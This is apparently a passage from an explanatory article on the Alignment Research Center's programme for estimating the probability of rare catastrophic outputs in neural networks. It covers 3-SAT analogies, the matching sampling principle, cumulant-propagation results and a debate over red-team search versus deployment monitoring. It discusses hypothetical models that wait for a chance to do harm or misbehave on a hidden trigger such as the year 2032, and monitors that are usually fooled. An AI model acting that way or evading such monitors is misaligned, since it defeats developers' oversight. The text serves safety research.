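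ARC replies that a good guess may be enough. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables 7/8 of the time, so a first guess at the chance that it satisfies all C clauses is (7/8)^C. For ARC's example formula, which has three clauses, the guess is 67%, and the true figure is 62.5% (20 of 32 possible assignments). With 200 clauses, the guess is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The guess could be far off for any one formula, but ARC notes that it is exactly right on average over randomly chosen formulas.

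The guess can be far off if someone chose the formula deliberately. When most clauses require variables to be true, assignments with many true variables tend to satisfy all the clauses at once, so the guess is too low. An estimator can correct for this by calculating the probability separately for each number of true variables, but other patterns need other corrections. A training process might also have selected a formula because many assignments satisfy it.

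In that case, ARC argues, the training process had enough information to show that the formula wasn't random. Estimates therefore don't have to be accurate for every possible network, as long as they use whatever information the model has or its training process used. A model that deliberately waits for a chance to do harm must contain something that leads it to act, and an estimator with the same information should be able to detect this. This is still a hope, because ARC has no general method for extracting the information.

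### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center gave its programme a more concrete target. Estimating a network's average output from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm, which reasons from the network's structure, can do at least as well in about the same time. The algorithm receives the network's parameters and an "explanation" of their structure. This explanation may be about as long as the parameters, and no human needs to understand it.

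ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. A network takes n-bit inputs, and the explanation suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the network would also output 1 on the other inputs.

The explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, called the context, and averaging the estimator's error over random contexts. In the most practical version of the principle, another program builds the explanation while the network trains. This takes about as long as the training, so the total computation would roughly double.

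Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. When the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, V is about μ, so the permitted squared error is about μ/N. An estimate of zero has a squared error of μ², which is within that limit whenever μ is below about 1/N. ARC is relying on the hope that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure to use.

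### Results on random networks

ARC started with networks whose weights are random, since these have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

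Their method, cumulant propagation, refines the normal approximation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders are the means and covariances. All higher orders are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The program approximates each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order, from those of the previous layer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the method matches sampling's accuracy in less time, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU, so they tested ReLU networks experimentally. They measured mean squared error as a fraction of the output's variance, so the score for N ordinary samples is exactly 1/N. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256 and with equal amounts of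 arithmetic, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

They also tested the method on rare events by estimating how often a value in the fourth layer exceeded 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method had an error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. This error is the root mean squared error over events of similar probability, divided by their root mean squared probability. Naive sampling would need more than six million runs to do as well. The method outperformed all the baselines until the probabilities fell to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸. This is good evidence that an estimate can be accurate without any failing input, although a search could have found failures here, since a few million random inputs would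 contain several.

The programs need less arithmetic than sampling, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often take longer to run because nobody has seriously optimised them. The Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes algorithms that roughly match or beat sampling on random 3-SAT formulas, but not on a harder problem about random matrices.

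Deep networks remain difficult even when their weights are random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is running a contest to improve its algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the existing methods break down as networks get deeper. One contestant tested this kind of method on networks 32 layers deep and 256 wide and found that it did worse than sampling.

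Trained networks are even harder. ARC explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a program that keeps only the low orders would discard them. The explanation might help identify which ones to keep. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as the network learned. In 2025, ARC had a partial solution for networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second was trained. These networks are far simpler than a chatbot.

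### Structure, search and monitoring

The best argument for ARC's programme is that a dangerous trigger could be as hard to find as an input that produces a given hash. More searching wouldn't help then, and developers can't train a model on failures they never see. An estimate based on the model's structure could in principle reflect the danger, and training could then reduce it.

For a developer deciding about a release now, search is clearly the better choice. It works on full-sized models and produces failures that people can read and check. An extrapolated estimate comes with no example, so there may be no sign when it is wrong. In the discussion of Xu's post, ARC acknowledged that it is hard to know whether such estimates are reasonable, especially once a developer trains against them. A useful estimator would also have to account for a model's long answers and the programs it runs,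 which Hilton agrees sounds "scarily ambitious". The reader who raised the problem of linked checks thought success fairly unlikely. ARC agreed that everything working out as hoped was not that likely, but said it had other routes to try.

Another reader questioned whether developers need the estimate at all. If the failure detector is a weaker model that developers trust, and it is quick enough to run once on each output, they could use it to monitor the stronger model during deployment and block anything dangerous. The reader thought this would solve most, though not all, of the problems that tail-risk estimation is meant to solve.

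ARC replied that monitoring doesn't give developers a model they believe is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring lets them catch a dangerous action and train against it, but in some situations the model may have no safe action to take instead. Xu's original example also assumes a detector that takes too many resources to run on every output. The reader accepted that preventing failures in advance is valuable when developers can't retrain a model as problems appear, but pointed out that both approaches depend on a robust detector.

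However, they don't need it to be equally good. ARC thinks an estimator could work with a detector that has a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe. A monitor that weak would let almost every catastrophe through, but an ideal estimator could still distinguish a small probability of detection from none. If a developer already has a fast and reliable monitor, the reader's argument is strong, and ARC's methods are too far from practical use to be an alternative. Monitoring is a much weaker substitute when the detector is slow or usually fooled, or when blocking an action is itself dangerous.

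Hilton expects estimation to work together with search. In the earlier example, where a model misbehaves once it classifies the year as 2032, a red team could randomize details such as the president's name, so that some combination might trigger that classification. The estimator might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and calculate that the model would misbehave if all three fired, even if nobody could write an article that makes them do so.
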